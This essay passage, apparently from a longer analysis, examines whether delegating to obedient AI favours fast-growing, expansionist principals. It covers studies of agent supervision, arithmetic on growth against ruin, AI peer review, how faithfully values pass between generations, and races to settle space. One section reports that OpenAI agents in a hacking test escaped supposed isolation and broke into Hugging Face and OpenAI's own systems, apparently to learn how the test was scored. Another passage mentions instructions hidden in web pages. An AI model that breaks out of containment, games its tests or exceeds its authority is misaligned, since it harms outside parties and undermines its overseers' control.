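next stage's output = (0.75 ÷ *X*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where *X* is how many times larger the previous stage's output has become and human effort stays the same. Doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by about 43%. An unlimited supply raises it by only 59%, and the gain shrinks again at every later stage. With five steps between a line of code and a release, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%. Agents do better than this because they also help with some of the later steps. MIT Sloan reports the researchers' conclusion that the gains depend on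 whether AI relieves those later constraints or merely speeds up one stage.

The remaining human effort includes deciding what to build and preparing it for users, as well as supervision. An owner who stopped checking the AI's work would therefore remove only part of the limit.

Profits show a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people about their organisations, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share that had moved beyond trials to wider use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of all respondents who said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%. That share would not reflect further gains at organisations where AI had already added to profit.

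### Using AI and supervising it less

Most of this evidence concerns the benefit of using AI rather than of supervising it less. The clearest case is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combines three experiments on a total of 4,867 developers. Companies gave a random selection of them an AI tool that suggested code, and those who used it completed about 26% more tasks. This is good evidence that AI can help even when a person decides whether to accept each suggestion.

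Supervising AI can also take as much time as the AI saves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The researchers separately labelled the time people spent reading the AI's suggestions and cleaning up its code, which is a closer measure of supervision than the overall slowdown. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is mainly of historical interest.

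The estimate of 1.46 from the software company mixes the two effects because He and colleagues wanted to measure the total effect of adopting AI, including the move to automated review. The GitHub comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision either. Developers who adopted autonomous agents could also use agents that worked alongside them, and people still had to review the resulting pull requests.

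None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean giving many companies the same AI and the same kind of work, then requiring human approval at a random half of them.

The McKinsey survey hints at what such a test might find. About 6% of respondents said AI had brought their organisation significant value and at least 5% of its operating profit. In most business functions, these organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be using agents widely. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check the AI's output. The most successful users of AI seem to delegate more without giving up supervision. But this group contains only 92 respondents, and profitable companies may have more money for both agents and checks.

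Even at a leading AI company, people still often intervene in agents' work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents did 3.1 workdays of work in mid-August for every workday of its human researchers. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of those tasks would have failed without intervention. Some interventions may have saved only a little time, but an owner who never stepped in would probably have lost some of those successes.

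People who use AI agents a lot still supervise them. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its AI systems, including its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which lets the agent keep working while a person supervises it.

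Requiring fewer approvals may also be a better use of attention. Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. This may be because agents rarely ask to do anything unwise, or because people have stopped reading the requests. If people have stopped reading them, an owner who requires approval loses time and gains little safety.

People don't have to supervise AI less as it becomes more capable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent separately from how capable they make it. Some of those choices may still put developers at a competitive disadvantage.

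### When agents exceed their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

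On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Computing power for one kind of training fell sharply while researchers adjusted, and OpenAI paused some of that training for two weeks. Hugging Face also had to deal with a break-in, although it had delegated nothing to these agents.

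Restricting an AI may disrupt research less than it seems to. In August, OpenAI limited where researchers could run Astra, its most advanced model, because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59% over the following week. But researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. The other work may have been less valuable, however.

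These agents did things their developer didn't want, so the incidents show what can go wrong when people delegate to imperfectly aligned AI. An intent-aligned agent wouldn't knowingly break into a company against its principal's wishes, but it could still misunderstand those wishes, like the assistant in Christiano's example who bought apples for an employer who preferred oranges. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents have more room to misread what a user wants when people oversee them less. A well-designed agent would ask before doing anything hard to undo, but only if it noticed that the instruction was ambiguous.

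Accidents would remain too. An obedient agent might wrongly treat a customer database as backed up and delete the only copy. If the law held owners responsible for what their systems do, the owner would also have to compensate anyone the agent harmed.

Perfect obedience could make fraud worse. A criminal could send an agent a false invoice, or hide instructions in a web page and make them look like the owner's. The criminal's own AI would also obey, inventing the most convincing lies it could. An owner who lets an agent make thousands of payments without approval could lose a lot of money before noticing.

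### Growth and ruin

Suppose a principal that delegates broadly grows at a continuously compounded 30% a year but has a 5% chance each year of losing 99% of what it owns. A cautious rival approves every important decision itself, grows at 10%, compounded the same way, and never suffers such a loss. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured either the extra growth or the risk.

The delegator's average wealth is misleading, because a few lucky delegators raise it a lot. Its typical growth over a long period depends on the average of the logarithm of its wealth:

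typical delegator's growth = 30% + 5% × ln(0.01) ≈ 30% − 23% = 7%

A typical delegator therefore eventually falls behind the cautious principal, though this can take a long time. After 20 years, the cautious principal owns 7.4 times what it started with, while a delegator that has had one disaster owns about 4 times its starting amount. But 36% of delegators have had no disaster by then, and they own about 400 times what they started with. Even after a century, a delegator has a 44% chance of being ahead of the cautious principal.

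If there are many delegators and their disasters are independent, the lucky ones more than make up for the rest. Each year, disasters destroy only about 5% of the group's wealth:

growth of delegators as a class = 30% + ln(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 30% − 5% = 25%

So broad delegation can win even though most of the principals who try it eventually lose. The table shows both rates for different levels of risk.

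| Yearly chance of disaster | Typical delegator | Delegators as a class, if disasters are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 29% |
| 3% | 16% | 27% |
| 5% | 7% | 25% |
| 10% | −16% | 20% |

The class can't keep growing at 25% forever if each delegator is on its own. Nearly all the class's wealth belongs to delegators who have never had a disaster, and of 1,000 who start out, only about one will have avoided disaster for 135 years. Once that one fails too, the class's growth falls towards 7%. A delegator can avoid this by splitting its wealth among many separate businesses and using profits from the successful ones to restart those that fail. If the businesses fail independently, its own wealth can then grow at close to 25%.

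But delegators may well fail together. If they all rely on the same AI model, a flaw in it could ruin them all at once. As a group, they would then grow at only about 7% over the long run, the same rate as a typical delegator. On average, they would have 20 good years between disasters. Those years would multiply their wealth by about 55 relative to that of cautious actors, and then a disaster would divide it by 100.

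When only some disasters are shared, those matter most. With a total risk of 5% a year, delegators as a class still outgrow cautious principals if shared disasters happen less often than about once every 24 years. Cautious principals might not escape a shared disaster either, since it could ruin their customers and banks.

A delegator can also keep some of its wealth where its AI systems can't touch it. Suppose it holds back a tenth, which grows at only 10%, and rebalances to keep that proportion. Its growth between disasters falls from 30% to 28%, but a disaster now leaves it with about 11% of its wealth instead of 1%, so its typical growth rises from 7% to about 17%. With these numbers, typical growth peaks at about 18%, when the delegator holds back about a quarter. The most successful principals may therefore let AI decide nearly everything about most of their wealth and keep the rest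 out of its control, rather than delegate as freely as possible.

### Letting AI check AI

Supervision would cost much less if AI could do it. Obedient AI reviewers would be fast and honest, but they could still miss problems.

Experience with scientific papers suggests that AI reviews are useful but incomplete. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. But 49% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

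Using several AI reviewers helps less than it might seem to, because they tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46% of the human panel's criticisms. About 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. These findings support using AI and human reviewers together.

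Shared blind spots can make several checks little better than one. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20% of serious mistakes. If they miss them independently, together they miss only 0.8%. But if half of the mistakes each one misses would be missed by all three, together they still miss about 10%. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that their weaknesses differed. The mistakes that every reviewer misses are also the most likely to ruin many delegators at once.

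AI review doesn't make human approval much faster unless people rely on it. At the software company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to completion. He et al. found that the company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers and eventually began approving some changes automatically. A principal that does this has delegated more broadly, even if it checks its agents' work more thoroughly than before.

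A principal that insists on human approval could have AI reviewers sort its decisions and send people only those that are large, hard to reverse or in dispute. It would keep control of the decisions that could ruin it, but would have to give up control of the others to save time on them. Suppose such checks slowed a delegator's growth by 2 percentage points a year and cut its yearly chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. It would typically grow at about 23% a year, compared with 7% without the checks and 10% for the principal that approves every important decision itself.

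## Whether values are passed on faithfully enough for selection to act

Inheritance is one of the three conditions for natural selection, and it can be strong or weak. Fast growth spreads a principal's values only if the principal keeps them. A 2-point growth advantage takes 230 years to turn 1% of all resources into half. In that time, a fortune passes through about nine generations of heirs, and a firm has dozens of chief executives. If expansionists' heirs are no keener on expansion than anyone else, expansionists lose the advantage with each death.

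### The breeder's equation

Farmers who breed cows for milk can predict how much the next generation will improve from a short formula:

response = heritability × selection

Selection on a trait is the difference between the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once for every offspring, and its average in the whole population. Heritability is the fraction of that difference that reappears in the offspring.

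In selection among principals, resources take the place of offspring. Suppose half of all wealth belongs to families that reinvest 40% of their income and half to families that reinvest 60%. After 25 years at a 5% return, the families that reinvest more own somewhat more than half, and selection has raised the wealth-weighted average rate of reinvestment by 1.2 percentage points, from 50% to 51.2%. The next generation will reinvest 1.2 points more than the last if heirs always save as their parents did, but less than 0.4 points more if heritability is 0.3.

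At a 50% return, selection over the same 25 years is 8.5 points, so the average rises by about 2.5 points even with a heritability of 0.3. If AI speeds up growth, selection can therefore raise the average even if many heirs don't share the values of those they inherit from.

### How many defectors a growing type can afford

The same idea gives a threshold for a type of principal that either keeps its values or loses them. Suppose the type grows 10% more per generation than everyone else, but a fraction *m* of its members adopt other values each generation, and nobody converts the other way. While the type is rare, its size relative to the rest changes each generation by a factor of

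1.1 × (1 − *m*)

It spreads only if this is above 1, so *m* has to be below about 9%. The table gives the limit on *m* for the yearly advantages used earlier, assuming 25-year generations.

| Yearly advantage | Growth relative to others in a generation | The type spreads if it loses fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.03 times | 2.5% |
| 2 points | 1.65 times | 39% |
| 20 points | 148 times | 99.3% |

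The last row seems to allow such large losses because it counts them only once every 25 years. If owners reconsidered their aims every year, a type with a 20-point advantage could lose at most 18% of its members a year before the losses outweighed its advantage.

A type that clears the threshold may still never take over. If it grows 10% faster than its rivals but loses 5% of its members to defection each generation, its share levels off at 45%, where defections cancel out its faster growth. If it loses only 1%, its share levels off at 89%.

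### Whether large families will dominate

Family size is the best-studied case of people passing on a trait that increases their numbers. Groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews have far more children than their neighbours, and some writers expect their descendants to reverse the worldwide fall in birth rates.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added the breeder's equation to the United Nations' population forecasts. The UN assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page noted that large families contribute more than their share of the next generation. If one mother has one child and another has three, the average mother has two children, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5. In the spread of family sizes they assumed, the gap between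 these two averages is always one child. They multiplied that gap by a heritability of 0.3, taken from studies of twins and relatives, so selection adds about 0.3 children per woman in each 30-year generation.

Their model projects that by the end of the century the world will average 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 in the UN's version, and have a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. A reviewer in the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* conceded that the calculation depends on strong assumptions but found the idea highly plausible.

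Heritability may be much lower in practice. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that people have only about 4% more children for each additional sibling they have, or 0.08 more for someone who would otherwise have two. Taken at face value, this finding would cut the effect of selection to about a quarter of what Collins and Page assumed.

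Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. In their example, women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters keep the type, so each woman has an average of 0.96 daughters like herself. Women of the low-fertility type average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility type. These converts don't make up the shortfall, so the whole population shrinks by just over 1% a generation.

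They also doubt that high-fertility groups will keep having large families. In 46 of the 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries they looked at, the number of children women had by age 30 had been falling. In the United States, religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s both had about 20% fewer children than their counterparts born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural change could alter their forecast, but the breeder's equation doesn't predict such change.

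Displacement depends on each type's share of the population, though, not on the total. In the example, the population shrinks, but the high-fertility type still settles at about three-quarters of all women. A type can shrink and still gain share if the others shrink faster. The depopulation argument is therefore much weaker as an argument against displacement. To stop the fertile type from gaining share while it is rare, the loss per generation would have to be above 72%, not 20%.

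A steady supply of new reasons to leave a high-fertility way of life could keep it from taking over. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews two models by Kolk and colleagues. In one, children follow their parents very closely and high fertility inevitably takes over. Low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing lifestyles that make small families attractive. Expansionists' heirs may similarly turn away from expansion, since rich societies keep inventing new things to spend a fortune on.

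In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson is suspicious of the claim that selection is about to restore birth rates, because it didn't do so during the long decline of ancient Greece and Rome or in the past few centuries. One of the authors he was criticising replied that anyone who expects a lasting decline must explain how culture can keep outweighing a force that builds up every generation. Neither has shown whether selection or culture has the larger effect.

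### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent work extends this worry to values in general. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change that selection doesn't correct, whether or not the change is random. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that norms change faster within cultures than they did a few centuries ago, that there are fewer distinct cultures, and that the selection pressure on each is weaker. Bad customs used to cause poor villages to starve or lose wars, but they hardly ever destroy rich countries.

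Hanson treats falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of cultural drift, because healthy species don't shrink in times of plenty. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* gives two possible explanations. Habits that once led to children may no longer do so now that contraception exists, or cultural evolution may have become too weak to correct such mistakes. The second is more worrying, because the mistakes would then accumulate. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a summary of his case, Hanson expects innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years as the population falls. He thinks that even if the Amish replaced everyone else, their culture would drift too unless they were better at limiting change.

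If Hanson is right about the present, his 2021 prediction that our descendants will want descendants and little else must be a long way from coming true. Selection can't make people single-minded about growth while their values are changing faster than it can act on them. This drift partly protects a slow-growing principal, because the grandchildren of its most aggressive neighbours will probably be less aggressive.

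AI could remove that protection. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that people will let capitalism run much of the AIs' world, even though they resist letting it run more of their own, and that the resulting competition will be strong enough to end drift. He fears that people might prevent this by loving AIs too much and shielding them from the market, or by hating them too much. But if all AI is obedient, competition among AI systems selects for whatever serves their owners. It selects among the owners' values only if owners with unprofitable values lose control of their wealth, which slow growers want to avoid.

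### Firms and foundations

Most large principals are organisations, whose aims must survive changes of staff rather than births. Christiano pointed out that a foundation can grow only by hiring, so its aims slowly move towards those of the people it can hire. In the breeder's equation, this means the heritability of its aims is low.

The Ford Foundation is a well-known example of drift from a founder's values. Henry Ford II resigned from its board in 1976, complaining that the staff didn't appreciate the capitalism that had paid for their work. Written instructions don't prevent this drift either. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen for two centuries. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to about $5 million and Philadelphia's to about $2 million. But as apprenticeship died out, hardly anyone qualified for the loans, and the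 trustees found other uses for the money.

Firms may preserve their aims better than foundations do, at least the aims that make them grow. Nokia began as a Finnish pulp mill in 1865 and later made rubber boots and telephones, but it needed to make money from all of them. A company that stops pursuing profit may go bankrupt or attract a buyer who restores the old priorities, while a foundation faces no such check. This difference would favour expansionist principals over reflective ones even if both had equally loyal founders.

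An aim can spread among firms without lasting long in any one of them. Suppose growth-minded firms grow 2 percentage points a year faster than others, change leaders every ten years, and have a 90% chance of keeping their ambition each time. Only about 9% of them would stay growth-minded for 230 years. But in each decade their faster growth would multiply their relative size by 1.22, which more than makes up for losing a tenth of them. Their combined share of all resources would rise to about 45% and stay there. Examples of firms that lost their founders' drive are therefore poor evidence that selection isn't working.

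### Copies and successors

Carl Shulman and Christiano both expect software to make inheritance much more faithful, for different reasons. Shulman argues that comparing copies and using error-correcting codes should make serious copying errors many orders of magnitude rarer than mutations in living things. Christiano argues that people have only ever been able to extend their influence through what he calls very lossy copies, because every child starts with a fresh set of values. He thinks this loss would end if one generation could decide what the next one wanted.

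However, a principal that ran identical software for a century would keep its aims perfectly but fall behind rivals that upgraded. An upgrade is a new design, and error-correcting codes can't show whether its aims match the old one's, so somebody has to spend time and money checking. A principal that would be content with any powerful successor can skip the check, so it can adopt new designs sooner and send copies to places it can't supervise. Empires have lost colonies this way, though some of those colonies became very influential. If this advantage is large, competition will keep shaping values instead of leaving them fixed where they started.

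But there is also pressure towards faithfulness, because a principal that insists on faithful successors has more successors like itself. Competition may therefore favour a moderate degree of faithfulness. The best degree is probably lower when new territory or technology has just opened up, because speed is most useful then and new designs are hardest to predict.

Carelessness also has to be inherited to spread. Suppose checking successors slows a careful principal's growth by 1 percentage point a year. Over 25 years, careless principals grow about 28% larger than careful ones. Carelessness then spreads only if fewer than 22% of their successors turn out to be careful, and a principal that doesn't check its successors can't ensure that. A successor that happened to care strongly about its own values would start checking its own successors and keep doing so.

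If every AI is intent-aligned, a new system serves its owner whether or not anyone has checked it, so most of the effort of checking is unnecessary. But the owner's values can still change, or control can pass to heirs, boards or voters with different values. An AI that obeys a founder will obey her wasteful grandson just as well, unless she tells it to follow her original wishes after her death, as a trustee would. An owner who uploaded herself would again face the harder problem of preserving her values each time she improved her own mind.

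### Faithful copying protects everyone's values

An obedient AI trustee could preserve a monastery's values as well as a conqueror's. It would keep the monastery's endowment from a greedy abbot and the conqueror's empire from an heir with no interest in expansion. Until now, the second kind of loss has done a great deal to limit expansion. If both kinds stopped, heritability in the breeder's equation would be 1, and any difference in growth rates would have its full effect on the actors' shares.

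Faithful copying would also stop new kinds of principal from arising, so its effect depends on which kinds exist when it begins. If nobody at that point wants to expand forever, nobody ever will, but if even a few do and they grow faster than everyone else, their ambition will not fade as it is passed on.

Expansionists might still appear even if contented principals pass on their values almost perfectly. Suppose that one copying mistake gives a millionth of the world's resources to a principal that has a 2-point growth advantage and passes on its own values perfectly. On the earlier arithmetic, its successors would hold half of everything in about 690 years. The opposite mistake would do expansionists much less harm, because a contented offshoot would fall behind.

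Reflective principals could preserve only their ability to keep deciding, but each round of reflection might turn them into a different type of actor. An expansionist that is sure of its aims has no reason to take that risk.

### When there are only a few principals

Luck can outweigh selection when there are few competitors. Suppose two principals start with equal wealth. One's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster on average, but the growth of each varies randomly from year to year by about 20 points, roughly as much as a stock market's. The slower one has a 36% chance of being ahead after 25 years and a 24% chance after a century. With a thousand independent principals of each kind, the luck would nearly cancel out, and the faster kind would almost certainly own more.

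Chance may affect a large group of principals as much as a small one, because wealth runs in families much as fertility can. *Matrilineal Fertility Inheritance Detected in Hunter–Gatherer Populations* cites a result by Nei and Murata that inherited fertility strongly reduces a population's effective size. The smaller the effective size, the more chance affects which genes survive. When success runs in families, a few lineages account for most of the descendants, so it matters more which families were lucky early on.

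If only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, as Davidson expects, one leader's temperament or one bad decade could matter more than a 2-point advantage. Luck would be less likely to offset a 20-point advantage, which in the two-principal example would leave the slower principal with less than a 1% chance of being ahead after 25 years.

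## Whether an early lead in claiming resources lasts

A lead that began as luck can become permanent if it determines who gets unclaimed resources. Space is the extreme case, because nearly everything in it is unclaimed. Models of who would get it are also unusually explicit, because the speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit what anyone could reach.

### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined settlers spreading from star to star. They travel in "seeds", ships that can each found a colony, and land at "oases", such as stars. A colony grows at its oasis before using what it has gathered to launch more seeds, many of which break down or hit dust on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to land gets each one. Hanson ignores differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis afterwards.

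Two quantities decide how a type of colony fares:

surviving seeds per colony = resources gathered ÷ (cost of a seed × seeds launched per survivor)

average speed = distance flown ÷ (time at the oasis + time in flight)

Suppose every seed flies 100 light-years at 90% of the speed of light, which takes about 111 years. One type of colony grows for 100 years before it launches, and ten of its seeds survive. Another launches after 50 years, when it has the resources for only one surviving seed. The first type multiplies tenfold each generation and the second never increases, but the second advances at an average of 62% of light speed, compared with 47% for the first. After 10,000 light-years the second type is 5,000 years ahead, so it has first choice of every star.

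Settlers at the frontier who can still multiply could give up some of that growth to move faster. Hanson concludes that selection continues until they have no growth left to give up. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives, so the colony has used everything it gathered to keep its place at the frontier.

Settlers under this pressure would devote enormous resources to tougher seeds. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the flight, a seed that faces half the danger per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, so it is worth a million plain ones.

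Settlers who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they chase the frontier instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. The first wave has no reason to stop for resources that can't support fast growth, so a slower wave could use them later. But if the slower wave started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume.

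Property rights could stop settlers from burning up common resources in a race to expand, if somebody enforced them. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list reply to Wei Dai, explained why enforcement would be hard. Without property rights, settlers already move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so property rights could only slow them down. Anyone who slipped ahead of the permitted frontier would then be very hard to catch, and doing so would take roughly exponentially more resources as their lead grew.

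### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

Shulman argues that any probe that founds colonies needs an AI system, star maps and a vast library of technical knowledge. Instructions to eventually create happy lives might add a billionth to that data, and the data might be a tiny part of the probe's mass. He supposes that the instructions slow the probe by a trillionth. A Eudaimonian probe would then travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years in the time a Locust probe travels 10 billion. The uneven spacing of stars and the occasional collision would make far more difference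 than that hundredth of a light-year.

Even a speed advantage of a trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround their neighbours if there were always more empty space ahead. If the two civilisations began 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would have a lead of 10 light-years after travelling 10 trillion. But the universe is expanding, and nothing launched today can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in an image such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past this limit. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region that people could still influence the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, roughly 5% of those now visible. Its edge is some 15 or 16 billion light-years away, so the Locusts would run out of room long before their lead reached 10 light-years.

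The Eudaimonians can therefore put off creating happy lives until their probes reach the most distant galaxies. Until then they behave much as the Locusts do. They burn some resources to travel faster, as long as the extra speed gains them more resources than they burn. As unclaimed space runs out, the extra speed gains them less, so they stop. Shulman also expects software to copy their values accurately enough for the plan to last the whole journey.

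In a comment, Hanson agreed that a civilisation with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of whatever resources hadn't been burned, but said it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and wait to use an oasis for its own purposes until it was too far behind the frontier to matter. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

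Shulman's answer is a good one if all AI is obedient, because the probes will wait as long as their owners told them to, and the owners need self-control only until launch. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the character of future settlers would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Shulman's plan needs much less coordination, because the Eudaimonians can carry it out whatever the Locusts do.

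### What it costs to launch

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonies, and there might be very few. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation could send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach instead of hopping from star to star. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart over about 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun to power the launches. Each probe carries a device that copies itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume this device weighs 30 grams, but also give figures for one weighing 500 tonnes.

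| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed with a 30-gram device | With a 500-tonne device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The third column shows how long the swarm would have to collect sunlight to power the whole programme. The fastest probes need less energy than those at 80% because they slow down with antimatter, which makes them much lighter. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.

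Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must leave at 99% of light speed for one to reach the farthest galaxies. That number grows exponentially with the amount of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion.

If Armstrong and Sandberg's plan works, every colony could be at most two launches away from home. They conclude that settlers would then have far less opportunity to evolve toward the wildfire-like expansion Hanson describes. But competition on Earth could still have decided who owned the launchers.

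### Two rivals on one planet

Shulman's civilisations start from different places, and his argument depends on this more than it seems to. Suppose two civilisations are 10 light-years apart, both send probes at almost the speed of light, and whoever reaches a place first keeps everyone else out. If they launch together, each gets half of all distant territory. If one launches later,

later civilisation's share = (1 − delay in years ÷ separation in light-years) ÷ 2

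A one-year delay leaves the delayed actor with 45%, and a five-year delay leaves it with 25%. With a ten-year delay it gets nothing, because its rival's probes have already passed its home.

Two principals on Earth start from almost the same place, so if their probes are equally fast, the one that launches later arrives second everywhere and gets nothing new. Even Shulman's speed difference of one trillionth would put the Eudaimonians second everywhere, though only by about four days after 10 billion light-years. Luck would matter more than so small a gap, and each side would probably win many galaxies. If the Locusts were faster by a larger margin, luck would help the Eudaimonians much less.

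A later launch can still win if the probe is faster. A formula in Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the longest delay that a faster probe can make up:

delay in years = distance in light-years × (1 ÷ slower speed − 1 ÷ faster speed)

Suppose one principal launches a probe at 99% of the speed of light, and another launches one 100 years later at 99.9%. The second probe passes the first after about 11,000 light-years, around a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. The early principal keeps the nearer stars in that direction, and the later one can claim everything beyond them. Over a billion light-years, traveling faster by one part in a billion makes up for launching a year later.

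An early launch therefore secures distant territory only if the probes travel at close to the highest speed anyone will ever reach. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might wait until their technology has stopped improving. If they do, he finds, the richer of two groups that start together wins everywhere, because it can send the same probes to the same destinations slightly faster. A group with 51% of the solar system's resources could take everything outside the solar system, so losing a small share of resources on Earth could mean losing almost all the resources available later.

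The poorer group could avoid this by launching early in secret, or by concentrating its energy on a few destinations and hoping that its rival doesn't notice. It would also benefit if dust or radiation kept everyone below the same top speed, since extra wealth would then not make probes faster. The richer group could still send more probes, each with another chance of arriving first. Rivals could waste any amount of matter on these extra probes, although Sandberg otherwise doubts that fast settlement would use up much of what it reached.

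A group with fewer resources can also overtake a richer one by growing before it launches. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches immediately for a destination 200 light-years away, travels at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group that launched immediately could reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches a faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to gather for more than 7 years but less than 40. The richer group could have done the same, so Sandberg calls its early launch a major strategic mistake. Hanson's 1998 model similarly implies that settlers who want to stay competitive shouldn't leave the solar system in earnest until growth there has begun to slow.

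### The price of waiting

Actors lose very little by waiting if nobody else launches. Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that the part of the universe within reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, that is about four galaxies a year, or about 400 if everyone spent a century deciding what to do with the universe.

A principal that waits a century alone loses about as little, provided rivals have already agreed how to share what they find, such as by lottery or in equal portions. Without an agreement, it could lose all 20 billion galaxies if a rival on Earth launched at top speed during that century.

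Sandberg notes that the ability to coordinate disappears over large distances, so someone would have to enforce such an agreement before the probes left. Controlling launches could be difficult. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a group with 1% of the solar collectors could aim probes at every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed after saving energy for 25 days. Reaching a single galaxy at that speed would take about six years of humanity's present energy use, which a small breakaway group might one day be able to supply.

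A group that fled fast enough towards the edge of the reachable universe could also get too far ahead for anyone to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg think a government determined to prevent this would have to get there first. It could send "police probes" to most of the universe only to stop others from settling. So even a principal with no wish to expand might have a reason to launch early.

A reflective principal could also launch early and decide later how to use the galaxies. Shulman suggested that probes could carry an instruction to obey orders sent after them. Deliberating for a century would put only about one galaxy in 50 million beyond the reach of those orders. If that rate held, deliberating for a billion years would put roughly a fifth out of reach. The most distant probes would therefore need instructions about what to do if no orders came.

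This doesn't help a principal that wants to think about whether to launch at all. It might worry that distant colonies would one day fight each other, or that some would create suffering too far away for anyone to stop. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk saw a race to launch as one of the more serious ways for reflective people to lose, and added that a race could make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere.

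### Attack and defence

All these leads last only if whoever claims a place can hold it. Carlsmith is amazed by how confident some people are that defenders would have the advantage in space.

The commenter argued that an early lead would last because places in space are far apart and sending anything to them quickly takes a lot of energy. Whoever arrives first can use a small fraction of the local resources to build defences, and an attacker would have to send far more than that to overcome them.

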